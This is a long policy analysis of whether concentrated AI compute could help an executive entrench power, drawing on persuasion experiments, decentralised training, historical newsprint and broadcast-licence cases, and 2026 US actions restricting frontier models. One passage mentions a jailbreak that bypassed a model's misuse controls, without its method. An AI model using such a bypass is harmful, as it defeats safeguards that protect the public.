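Two models in Epoch AI's data suggest how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance can fall. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January, scored about the same on the combined index with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times less. The newspaper's cluster could do a final training run of that size in twelve weeks. However, Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and the estimates exclude the experiments before the final run, which can use more compute than the run itself.

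Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured this using the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can offer, so competition keeps profit margins low. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it found that algorithms for running models become about three times as efficient each year, a result quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Efficiency gains don't necessarily narrow the gap between the executive and its critics. If both become ten times as efficient, the ratio between them stays the same, but the critics can do more with the chips they have. That is enough for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as searching a leaked archive or checking a budget. It helps less in contests such as hacking, where the critics' defences have to keep up with the government's newest attacks.

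Some efficiency gains may be greater for whoever has more compute. Switching from an older design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sixfold in a very small training run and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. Epoch AI takes these figures from a single study of small experiments and warns against extrapolating too far from them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency in a tiny run but multiplies it by a thousand in a huge one. If real methods behave like that, the two terms of the formula are not independent, because a larger share of compute also improves the efficiency ratio.

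Secrecy would also hurt followers. Developers often use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance for about 3 per cent of the compute. Critics would have to query a government's best system to distil it, so they would progress more slowly if the government kept that system to itself. Epoch AI's past trends don't capture this effect.

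### Training across scattered sites

If critics couldn't build a large cluster, they might pool small ones. Normally the machines in a training run exchange updates after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Over typical home internet, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way would take about 5,000 years.

The DiLoCo training method lets each site work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results, with only a small loss of quality. Compressing the updates further reduces the data sent between sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that frontier-sized runs over the internet are probably technically feasible, but that organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest such runs at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute had been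 growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends lasted. Adding sites also makes training less efficient, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

In a more recent run, about 20 participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, compares it to a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. Eight chips in an office are far easier to hide than a building that draws 25 megawatts, and no plausible size threshold would catch them. More volunteers could make much larger runs possible. At the peak speed of the volunteer project Folding@home, a run could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the amount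 used to train GPT-4.

The same techniques help large owners much more. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by one big cloud company across its own distant sites, which the company can link with dedicated fibre. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI designed a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, linked by 4,800 kilometres of cable, and found that the network would add less than 1 per cent to construction costs. Google DeepMind has since developed a version of these techniques that needs less bandwidth and copes better with hardware failures (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

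An executive that took over several companies' data centres could use them together without moving any chips. It could also spread a secret project over many ordinary-looking sites, which legislators would find harder to spot than one enormous campus.

### What more compute buys in politics

Researchers have measured persuasion more directly than any other political use of AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

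Ten times as much training compute increased persuasion by only about 1.6 points. On that trend, a president whose model had 48 times the compute of the opposition's would gain about 2.7 points per conversation. This gain grows much more slowly with compute than the square root used in the invented example. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) had already found sharply diminishing returns for short written messages.

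Other choices, such as post-training, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers also tested a small open model with 8 billion parameters, using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve drafts of each reply. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the method didn't rely on a small model alone, but an opposition party could still afford it.

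Reaching the whole electorate doesn't take much compute either. A conversation of 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with each of 40 million voters would take about 10²³ operations on the largest open model in the experiments, which has 405 billion parameters. The newspaper's 2,000 H100s could do this in under a week, even at a tenth of their peak speed. The hard part would be getting 40 million people to spend nine minutes talking to a party's chatbot. Control of television or of the apps people already use would help with that, but extra chips wouldn't.

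These experiments are good evidence against a president winning landslides simply by having more compute. They don't rule out superhuman persuasion by later systems, since they tested only models available by May 2025. The participants were also paid, and the experiments measured agreement with statements, not votes. Less than half of the effect remained a month later.

Other uses of compute have different returns. Auditing of opponents grows almost in proportion to compute, because each tax return can be checked separately, so twice as many AI auditors can check twice as many. Extra compute stops helping once the government has checked every opponent. Research is harder to divide. Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of AI researchers could be held back by the difficulty of splitting up their work and combining the results.

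Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. This faster growth in AI labour makes the uses whose benefits rise in proportion to it more worrying. A president who wanted to harass every donor and journalist in the country would gain more from it than one who wanted to change voters' minds.

### Controls that bind only one side

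The worked example assumes that the executive obeys the cap. If it doesn't, a law that looks even-handed can increase the executive's advantage. Suppose a licensing scheme halves the critics' share of compute to 2.5 per cent, while the executive exempts its own agencies on security grounds. The executive's advantage then doubles from 48 to 96.

Restricting models could do even more harm than restricting chips. Suppose the critics keep their 5 per cent of compute, but a new law bans recent open-weight models and leaves them with models a year behind the government's. At METR's faster rate of progress, the efficiency ratio would rise from 4 to about 11, and the government's advantage would rise to about 130. The government could present the ban as protection against hackers, and the Firefox attacks would give it a reasonable case.

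As Howard argued, controls on compute mainly bind people who obey the law. If a newspaper ran an illegal cluster, its editors could go to prison, and a hostile government would have an excuse to act against the paper. Training over the internet might let anonymous volunteers build a model in secret, but an electoral commission or a university could hardly join them.

This asymmetry strengthens the monopoly argument more than the raw ownership figures do. The argument is also stronger because chips are concentrated among five companies, so a president would need to pressure only a few owners, and because the best algorithms may work better at larger scale. However, critics with a modest cluster can currently use models only months behind the best, and the one political use that researchers have measured well gains little from extra compute. Together, these points suggest that an executive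 with 60 per cent of the chips would be much less dangerous if its opponents could still rent a few thousand and run recent open models on them. An exemption for small users would therefore be important, since a few thousand chips would help a newspaper much more than they would help the state.

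## What past state control of scarce goods shows

An exemption for small users would protect a newspaper only as long as officials respected it. No country has licensed AI chips domestically for long enough to show whether officials would do so, but governments have rationed newsprint, broadcasting frequencies and uranium for decades. The relevant details in each case are what was scarce, who allocated it, how much discretion they had, and what stopped them from abusing it. Much of the abuse that critics have alleged has not been demonstrated.

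### Newsprint in Mexico and India

From 1935 until April 1990, Mexican newspapers had one lawful source of newsprint, the state company PIPSA, which alone could make or import it. President Lázaro Cárdenas's government set up PIPSA after years of complaints about a private monopoly's prices and poor distribution. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its forerunners held the presidency throughout this period, so the company answered to the government that newspapers were supposed to scrutinise.

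Publishers felt threatened. Alejandro Junco, who published *El Norte* in Monterrey, had fought the newsprint monopoly for two decades when President Carlos Salinas opened the border to imports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Allows Newspapers to Import Own Newsprint*. The Inter American Press Association's *Mexico* (1990) compared PIPSA's old position to a sword of Damocles. PIPSA could also do publishers favours. In the early 1950s, they used the annual Freedom of the Press Day to thank the president for his help during a paper shortage.

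It is much less clear that control of newsprint kept the press compliant. Nieman Reports' *The Kept Mexican Press* (1992) flatly denies it and points to state advertising, which officials threatened to withdraw from papers that wouldn't suppress a story. Many owners needed no threats because siding with the government was convenient. The government still put pressure on newspapers after 1990, when it pulled all state-owned banks' advertisements from *El Financiero*, as the Los Angeles Times reported. This suggests that paper had not been its main means of control. However, free imports of newsprint may have made it easier for Junco's company to launch *Reforma*, an independent daily in Mexico City, in 1993. This evidence doesn't show how much the paper monopoly contributed to the press's compliance.

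India's government had a more precise tool. It limited newsprint imports, and from 1962 an official called the Controller capped how much each newspaper could use in a licence period, as Manupatra Academy's *Bennett Coleman and Co. and Ors. vs. Union of India* explains. The policy for 1972–73 went well beyond rationing by limiting newspapers to ten pages and barring companies that owned several titles from moving paper between them or using their own quota to start a new one. These rules affected the large newspaper groups most, and several of them sued.

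In *Bennett Coleman & Co. & Ors. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1972), the Supreme Court of India sided with newspapers that had challenged the government's newsprint policy, holding that it violated the constitution's guarantees of free speech and equality. The judges accepted that a government could ration a scarce import, but objected to officials using the ration to control how large newspapers could grow. They considered the policy's effect on the press as well as its stated purpose. A similar test would help a newspaper that lost access to AI chips, because it would not have to prove officials' motives.

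But this was the newspapers' second such victory. In *Sakal Papers (P) Ltd., and Others vs. The Union of India* (1961), the court had struck down a law that tied a newspaper's number of pages to its price. Eleven years later officials were limiting pages again, this time through the paper quota. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency, cut off the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi and began censoring the news directly. The court had given newspapers useful protection while the government obeyed its rulings, even though the government kept looking for other ways to restrict them. It could not keep them free once the government suspended normal politics.

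### Dollars for paper in Venezuela

Venezuela makes no newsprint. Its newspapers bought paper from Canada and the United States, and under currency controls they needed the government's permission to get the dollars. Approval could take months, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Venezuelan economic controls lead to newsprint shortage* (2014). In 2012 officials made the wait longer by removing newsprint from the list of priority imports.

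Between September 2013 and August 2014, 34 Venezuelan newspapers and magazines had trouble getting paper, and the shortage closed six and made four more suspend printing, according to a count by the Institute for Press and Society in Caracas cited in CPJ's *News rationed as Venezuela seeks to control newsprint* (2015). By early 2016, eight regional dailies had stopped printing, according to CPJ's *Venezuelan government newsprint squeeze forces newspaper to stop printing*. National news suffered too, because editors in Caracas had relied on regional reporters for news from outside the capital. One of those editors, Joseph Poliszuk, says in CPJ's *End of the print run for Venezuela's regional press* (2017) that many of the colleagues he used to call had left the country or given up journalism.

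Intent is harder to establish. The lack of currency affected at least one pro-government paper, although a spokesman for the campaign group Espacio Público told the International Press Institute (IPI) that it affected only independent and critical media. Caracas Chronicles' *Countdown to Newsprint-geddon, cont* (2014) says that the founder of the pro-government paper *VEA* had complained in 2010 about how slowly the currency agency worked. Another official newspaper helped *VEA* out. The World's *First toilet paper, now Venezuela is running out of newsprint* (2013) reported that cooking oil and toilet paper were also in short supply. Running out of dollars would have led to a newsprint shortage whatever the president thought of journalists.

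The evidence of deliberate pressure is stronger for the period after the government took more direct control of importing and distributing paper. Independent newspaper owners complained that the state supplier, CEAM, refused to sell to them, and a shortage of dollars doesn't explain why a supplier would turn away some customers and serve others. CEAM did not answer CPJ's questions. Its sales records, sorted by each newspaper's politics, would do much to show whether the pressure was deliberate.

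Officials had almost unlimited discretion. When *El Nacional*, one of the country's main papers, tried to get dollars at a government auction in early 2014, officials turned it down without explanation. They could also grant temporary relief. The currency agency briefly helped *El Impulso* in Barquisimeto in 2014, and the paper kept going for months by cutting pages and using help from Colombia. By September it was telling readers it would have to stop publishing, according to Caracas Chronicles' *On the brink of Newsprint-geddon* (2014).

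### RCTV's licence

RCTV was Venezuela's most watched television station until 27 May 2007, when its broadcasting licence expired and President Hugo Chávez's government took over its frequency. The case is the best available evidence on political licensing because an international court examined the decision and two research teams measured its effects.

The government had a real grievance, because the main private channels had welcomed the coup that removed Chávez for two days in April 2002. A university report cited in the judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the channels gave little coverage to demonstrations by his supporters and, once he was back in office, turned to films, cartoons and soap operas. Common Dreams' *Venezuela and the Media* (2007) defended the decision, arguing that democracies grant broadcasting licences for fixed terms and that most Venezuelan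 media were still private, uncensored and dominated by the opposition.

However, RCTV's main competitor, Venevisión, had behaved in much the same way during the 2002 coup. In 2004 its owner, Gustavo Cisneros, met Chávez and then softened the station's coverage because he feared for its survival. RCTV kept criticising the president, and in 2007 the government renewed Venevisión's licence but not RCTV's. The stations were also of similar size, so the comparison is unusually strong evidence of favouritism.

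The procedure made favouritism easy. The president could appoint and remove the regulator's directors. The rules gave law-abiding stations preference at renewal but, as the court agreed, no automatic right to be renewed. RCTV asked the regulator to carry out the renewal procedure, but the regulator never did, because the government held that there was nothing to decide once the licence had expired. Chávez had already announced the result to the armed forces in December 2006: "There'll be no new concession for that coup-supporting television channel". Officials later said the reason was media plurality, and told the court it was merely technical.

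Venezuela's Supreme Court, which Chávez's administration had enlarged from 20 justices to 32, ruled against RCTV. The Inter-American Court accepted plurality as a legitimate aim but found that the real aim was to "silence critics of the government", as quoted in Media Defence's *Inter-American court orders RCTV reinstatement*. It ordered Venezuela to return the frequency, Stabroek News reported in *Rights court tells Venezuela to restore opposition TV* (2015). By then RCTV had been off the public airwaves for eight years. It had moved to cable, but the government forced it off cable too in 2010.

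#### What the closure did to votes and news

*Collateral Censorship* (Kronick and Marshall, 2024) compares precincts where most households lost RCTV with other precincts. The channel soon reappeared on cable, so only households with a television but no cable lost it. The two groups of precincts had followed parallel voting trends before 2007. Afterwards, those where most households lost RCTV swung about two percentage points further against Chávez than the others, averaged over four elections.

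The closure reduced Chávez's vote among people who lost the channel. In December 2007 he narrowly lost a referendum that would have abolished presidential term limits, the only electoral defeat of his career. In surveys, his personal ratings fell further in places that lost RCTV than elsewhere, but opinions of the economy and of Venezuelan democracy did not. Kronick and Marshall conclude from this that people were punishing him for taking away their soap operas and game shows.

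Chávez benefited from changes in coverage at the stations that remained. Kronick and Marshall used language models to classify about 1,000 newscasts. They found that the share of news that put the government in a bad light fell by about ten percentage points on Venevisión and Televen, relative to the opposition news channel Globovisión. Globovisión became harsher in this period, so coverage on the other two may have softened by less than that. Kronick and Marshall attribute the shift to weaker competition, because critical newspapers did not soften in the same way, as they might have if everyone had been afraid. But fear would probably have affected broadcasters more than newspapers, which needed no broadcasting licence, because Chávez had publicly warned broadcasters that they could lose theirs early. Weaker competition and fear could both have contributed.

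Knight and Tribin (2019), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, studied what happened where viewers could switch to another opposition channel, Globovisión. Its broadcast signal reached only two large cities, Caracas and Valencia, and their surroundings. In those areas, households without cable watched more Globovisión, which replaced about half of the opposition news they had lost. Chávez's vote share fell by about seven points in those areas and five elsewhere. The gap shrank over time, possibly because viewers without the channel learned to discount what they were told.

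The closure therefore did not entrench Chávez by itself. In 2008 Human Rights Watch still described public debate as vibrant, but said critics had strong incentives to censor themselves. Chávez won a second referendum on term limits in 2009 with 54 per cent of the vote. A pro-government investor bought Globovisión in 2013, at about the time regional newspapers were running out of paper. The opposition still won the legislature in 2015. Control of licences and paper seems to have given the government an advantage for years without deciding every election.

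### The Washington Post's television stations

In the early 1970s, *The Washington Post*'s parent company owned two television stations in Florida, WJXT in Jacksonville and WPLG in Miami. American stations then had to renew their licences with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) every three years, and a rival could ask the commission to refuse. In the renewal round that followed the *Post*'s Watergate reporting, rivals challenged only those two of Florida's roughly 30 stations, according to Poynter's *A Rememberance of Courage*.

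If the challengers had picked two of the 30 stations at random, the chance of choosing that pair would have been 1 in 435. Poynter adds that the two were better managed than most of the others, and that the challengers had close political ties to President Nixon and Vice President Agnew. The White House tapes later revealed a discussion of the stations. This is good evidence of a political motive, but it does not show that Nixon told anyone to file a challenge.

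The *Post* kept both stations, and the attempt had no visible effect on its Watergate coverage. The president appointed FCC commissioners but did not command them, and the challengers had to make a public case against stations with good records. It also helped that an American station stays on the air while the commission considers its renewal, whereas RCTV went off the air because its regulator did nothing. A compute licence that lapsed unless an official acted would put its holder in RCTV's position.

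As in Mexico, the US government had several ways to press for friendlier news. Besides licences, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ideological plugola and media bias* lists Agnew's attacks on the television networks and the White House's use of an antitrust case to frighten them.

### The atomic monopoly

The strongest counterexample is the U.S. government's monopoly on fissionable material, which was more complete than any of these. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the federal government control over the production, ownership and use of this material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. No president used that control to escape elections or the courts. Harry Truman, who signed the act, left office in January 1953 and handed the monopoly to a president from the other party.

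Congress had argued at length about who should run the atomic program. Scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against an earlier bill that would have given the armed forces a large role, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. The final law transferred authority from the army to a commission of five full-time civilians, with separate committees for scientific advice and military liaison, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent but could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

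A joint committee of Congress, with members from both houses and both parties, had a right to full and current information about the Atomic Energy Commission's work. In 1949 one of its Republican members, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, led a public campaign accusing the commission's chairman of mismanagement. An opposition party can check a president's power over a government monopoly when it has access to information about the monopoly and can publicly embarrass the people who run it.

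Government control of nuclear technology had considerable drawbacks. The Atomic Energy Act made a wide range of nuclear information secret by default, so most citizens and scientists could not judge the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions for themselves. The commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, a conflict of interest that lasted until Congress split the agency in 1974. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, after moving most of its civilian work to ordinary committees.

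Officials also used control of access to classified information against a critic. J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the wartime bomb laboratory and then chaired the commission's scientific advisers. In 1954 the commission revoked his security clearance, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He could no longer see the information he would have needed to argue with the government. The US government did not formally vacate the decision until 2022.

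The monopoly made the presidency more powerful in one important respect. The act allowed the president to order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and oversight of the material did not lead to shared control over the decision to launch them. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that people often cite the act as the only statutory basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although the act doesn't mention their use.

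The commission and the joint committee may also have done little to prevent entrenchment. A president could not have silenced a newspaper or a rival candidate by withholding plutonium, because neither needed it. The case shows that Congress can oversee a state monopoly for decades, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the opposition needed the monopolised good.

### Which cases people remember

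These cases don't show how often governments abuse such control. People write books about a president who goes after a newspaper, but not about the thousands of radio and television licences that the FCC renewed without incident in the same years. Judging licensing by its famous cases therefore makes it seem far more dangerous than it usually is.

Records for a fairer count exist. The White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973) prepared a briefing book with statistics on licences revoked or denied since 1934 and on the growth of challenges. But a simple total would mislead in the other direction, by hiding any targeting of critics. Only about 7 per cent of Florida's stations faced a challenge in 1973, and these included every station the *Post* owned there. A useful study would compare how often regulators refused critics with how often they refused similar applicants who kept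 quiet.

The closest thing to a broad insider review of FCC decisions is William Ray's *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (1990). Ray, who headed the commission's complaints and compliance division for seventeen years, looked for consistent principles in its past decisions and instead found that they shifted with the politics of the day under both parties. This is one official's reading of the files, without a statistical comparison, but it suggests that political influence on licensing went well beyond the Nixon years.

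Counting refusals also misses the cases in which intimidation worked best. The records show that the government renewed Venevisión's licence, and without Cisneros's own account of his meeting with Chávez, this would look like routine, fair licensing. A Mexican editor who dropped a story to stay on good terms with the paper supplier would likewise seem to have been treated fairly.

The countries also differ in more than their licensing rules, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of the rules from the effects of those other differences. The United States had independent courts, an opposition with real power in Congress and many privately owned media companies, so some bad licensing rules would probably not have harmed it. Venezuela was losing most of those protections while its newspapers were losing paper and its broadcasters were losing licences.

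### How chips differ from paper, airwaves and uranium

| Good | How soon a refusal hurts | Other ways to get it | Does a critic need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsprint | Within weeks or months, as stocks run out | Foreign donors, or publishing online | Yes, to print |
| Broadcasting frequency | Overnight, when the licence ends | Cable or satellite, for viewers who have it | Yes, to reach most homes |
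| Fissile material | Not applicable | None that is lawful | No |
| AI chips | Slowly if the critic owns them, at once if it rents them | Older chips, or foreign cloud services | Not to publish, but increasingly to compete |

A newspaper uses up paper every day, so an official can put pressure on it by delaying the next delivery. Chips keep working for years after their owner buys them, so a refusal to sell more would stop the newspaper group in the earlier example from expanding but would not shut down the 2,000 H100s it already had. The group would lose that protection if it rented computing time, which someone could cut off like a supply of paper, or if its chips needed a certificate that expired unless renewed, like a broadcasting licence.

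Denying a critic AI compute also does less harm today than denying it a broadcast frequency. RCTV lost most of its audience overnight when it lost its frequency, while a newspaper without AI can still report and publish. It would be slower at searching leaked documents and worse at defending itself against hackers. These disadvantages will grow if its competitors and the government come to rely on AI for most of their work. In this respect chips are becoming less like uranium, which critics never needed, and more like newsprint.

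Chips differ most from these earlier goods in what the government can do with its own supply. A president with a large stock of newsprint or control of every television frequency still needs people to write and watch, whereas chips can run systems that do the work of analysts, auditors and censors. The press cases all concern denying critics a scarce good. They provide no evidence on the other half of the monopoly argument, in which an executive builds up so much AI labour that it no longer needs people who might refuse an order. The atomic case comes a little closer, since the government did accumulate a decisive weapon, but no president could sensibly use it against American voters.

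Voters may also be less likely to punish a government for withholding chips. They punished Chávez for closing RCTV because millions of people noticed that their favourite programmes had gone, which seems to have bothered them more than the threat to democracy did. Readers would notice no such loss if a government cut off a newspaper's computing power. Most would learn about it only if the newspaper told them, and officials could blame a shortage. Publishing every refusal and long delay, with the applicant's name and the official's reasons, would at least give opponents evidence to cite.

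## What the US executive can already do without new compute laws

The US executive already has a good deal of say over advanced AI, though critics of compute laws often write as if it would have none without them. In June 2026, without a new law for the purpose, officials made one company withdraw two frontier models and persuaded another to hold back the full release of a third. A compute statute could give the president a new legal power or limit powers that presidents already use.

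The effect of a government power depends partly on whether it applies to chips or to models. Power over chips lets the government decide who may buy, hold or run the hardware, while power over models lets it decide who may use a trained system, regardless of who owns the machines it runs on. The most dramatic government actions of 2026 concerned models, whereas the Chip Security Act and most registry proposals concern chips.

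### A voluntary order and a compulsory directive

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking into computer systems. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order largely as a cyber defence measure and lists protecting military and civilian government networks among its priorities.

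According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. One clause states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Two days later, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) pointed out that the section would still create much of what a compulsory system would need, including a government benchmark for judging when a model had become dangerous.

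The Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing its findings on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it.

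The directive barred only foreigners from using the models, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A company can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but that doesn't establish the customer's nationality, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users to check.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this, and Sam Altman called the restriction bad news, since he had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Commerce Department lifted its directive against Anthropic at the end of June, and both Claude models returned on 1 July after customers had gone 19 days without them. A week later, when OpenAI's customers had waited 12 days, Axios reported that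 the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. A large company could therefore prepare for the government's tests while a smaller competitor had to guess what they were.

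The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the US AI testing framework. In September it received 132 pages, which disclosed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but The Information reported in early November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the White House's cyber office had since declined to hand over key documents. Reed (2026) reports in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the office withheld 30 records, citing national security.

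### The security case and the charge of licensing

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way to bypass the controls that stop people from using it for illegal activities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the letter followed concerns Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risks.

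If the jailbreak did give ordinary users the hacking abilities of a frontier model, the government had good reason to act within hours. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is among the administration's harshest critics on this subject, but its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

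Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a published test would show attackers which abilities most worry the government. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that the benchmarks can stay classified, but argues that officials should publish some measure of computing power or capability so that developers can tell whether the government will review their models.

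But a ban on foreign users is poorly matched to the danger, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Without seeing the letter, outsiders can't tell whether officials meant the order to apply to Americans as well.

Critics on both the right and the left say the June order creates de facto licensing, a system that is voluntary on paper but requires official consent in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval, and its author had predicted this when Trump signed it. Conner makes the same charge in Lawfare, but he also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so those two articles represent one person's view.

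The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for the charge of "de facto licensing." OpenAI showed officials its plans, restricted the launch when they asked, and opened it up after they agreed. It was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. The Center for American Progress calls that episode an implicit threat to every future frontier model. OpenAI may also have agreed with officials about the risk, or wanted to protect its government business. Whatever its reasons, the term fairly describes this launch. It is harder to say whether it describes a lasting system while the framework remains secret.

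The Center for American Progress also describes two ways a president could abuse the arrangement. Officials could treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to the latest models before an election, and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could also secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. The centre offers no evidence that either has happened. As long as the list of partners and the conditions stay secret, it would be hard for voters to detect such abuse or for an honest administration to disprove it.

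### Doubts about the legal basis

The government has not said publicly which law it used against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely. That act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials have fairly regularly sent these "is informed" letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

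The June directive went much further than a typical letter, which restricts dealings with particular buyers. It covered every foreign national, for models that had previously faced no export restrictions. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented. Its purpose is also in doubt. If officials were worried about hacking, they would have to explain how hacking counts as developing weapons of mass destruction, or cite a different legal power. Outsiders can't check their reasoning without seeing the letter.

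The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 would not have helped Anthropic much. It says only that one section of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, so it does not limit the department's powers under export law. The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act has a similar weakness.

OpenAI would have had even less to challenge in court, because the government had issued no order, only a request that OpenAI accepted. An informal request can therefore be harder to contest than a formal ban, even though it does less damage.

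Nobody has explained publicly why the government acted against Anthropic alone on 12 June, even though Anthropic said other companies' models had the same weakness. Just Security reports speculation that officials targeted the company because of an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence against this, since OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and still had to wait. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw products people were already using.

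The critics didn't agree on a remedy either. Dean Ball, who had by then left his job as a Trump administration AI adviser, called the directive "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on chips for China. Just Security reports that Thierer said the directive centralised control over "advanced computation", but Anthropic kept all its chips and could go on training new models, though its foreign employees couldn't use the two restricted ones. The directive showed how much power the government had over a model without controlling any of the hardware.

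### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The earlier dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on military systems or sabotage them. OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. In August the administration was still fighting over the designation in federal court.

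A government can buy from whichever company it likes, and any military would worry about a supplier that might withdraw its product during a war. But besides moving the government's business away from Anthropic, the designation marked an American company as a security risk after a disagreement over contract terms. Other developers would remember that when they negotiated with the Pentagon.

This dispute is more relevant to the risk of entrenchment than anything else in the 2026 record because of the uses at stake. A president who wanted to monitor political opponents or deploy weapons that needed no soldiers would need AI that made this possible. If developers can refuse to provide it, they check the president's power, much as a reluctant official or officer does. The Pentagon's reasons may have been entirely military, but if it can punish one company for refusing, others are less likely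 to refuse.

A national security memorandum of 5 June weakened this check further. It requires officials to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system on which national security personnel depend "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", as quoted by Just Security. This rule is sensible for a system that guides missiles, but it would also stop a developer from switching off its model after learning that the government was using it unlawfully, unless the government agreed.

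The memorandum was meant to prevent any company from cutting off the United States' access to its AI. A week later, the directive made Anthropic do this to American allies. Several allied governments that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems lost access overnight, and European politicians complained loudly about depending on American technology. The directive was lifted within three weeks. The timing suggests that such objections may have helped, but does not prove that they did. Foreign governments and large companies can put pressure on the White House in ways that a newspaper cannot.

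### Powers over chips

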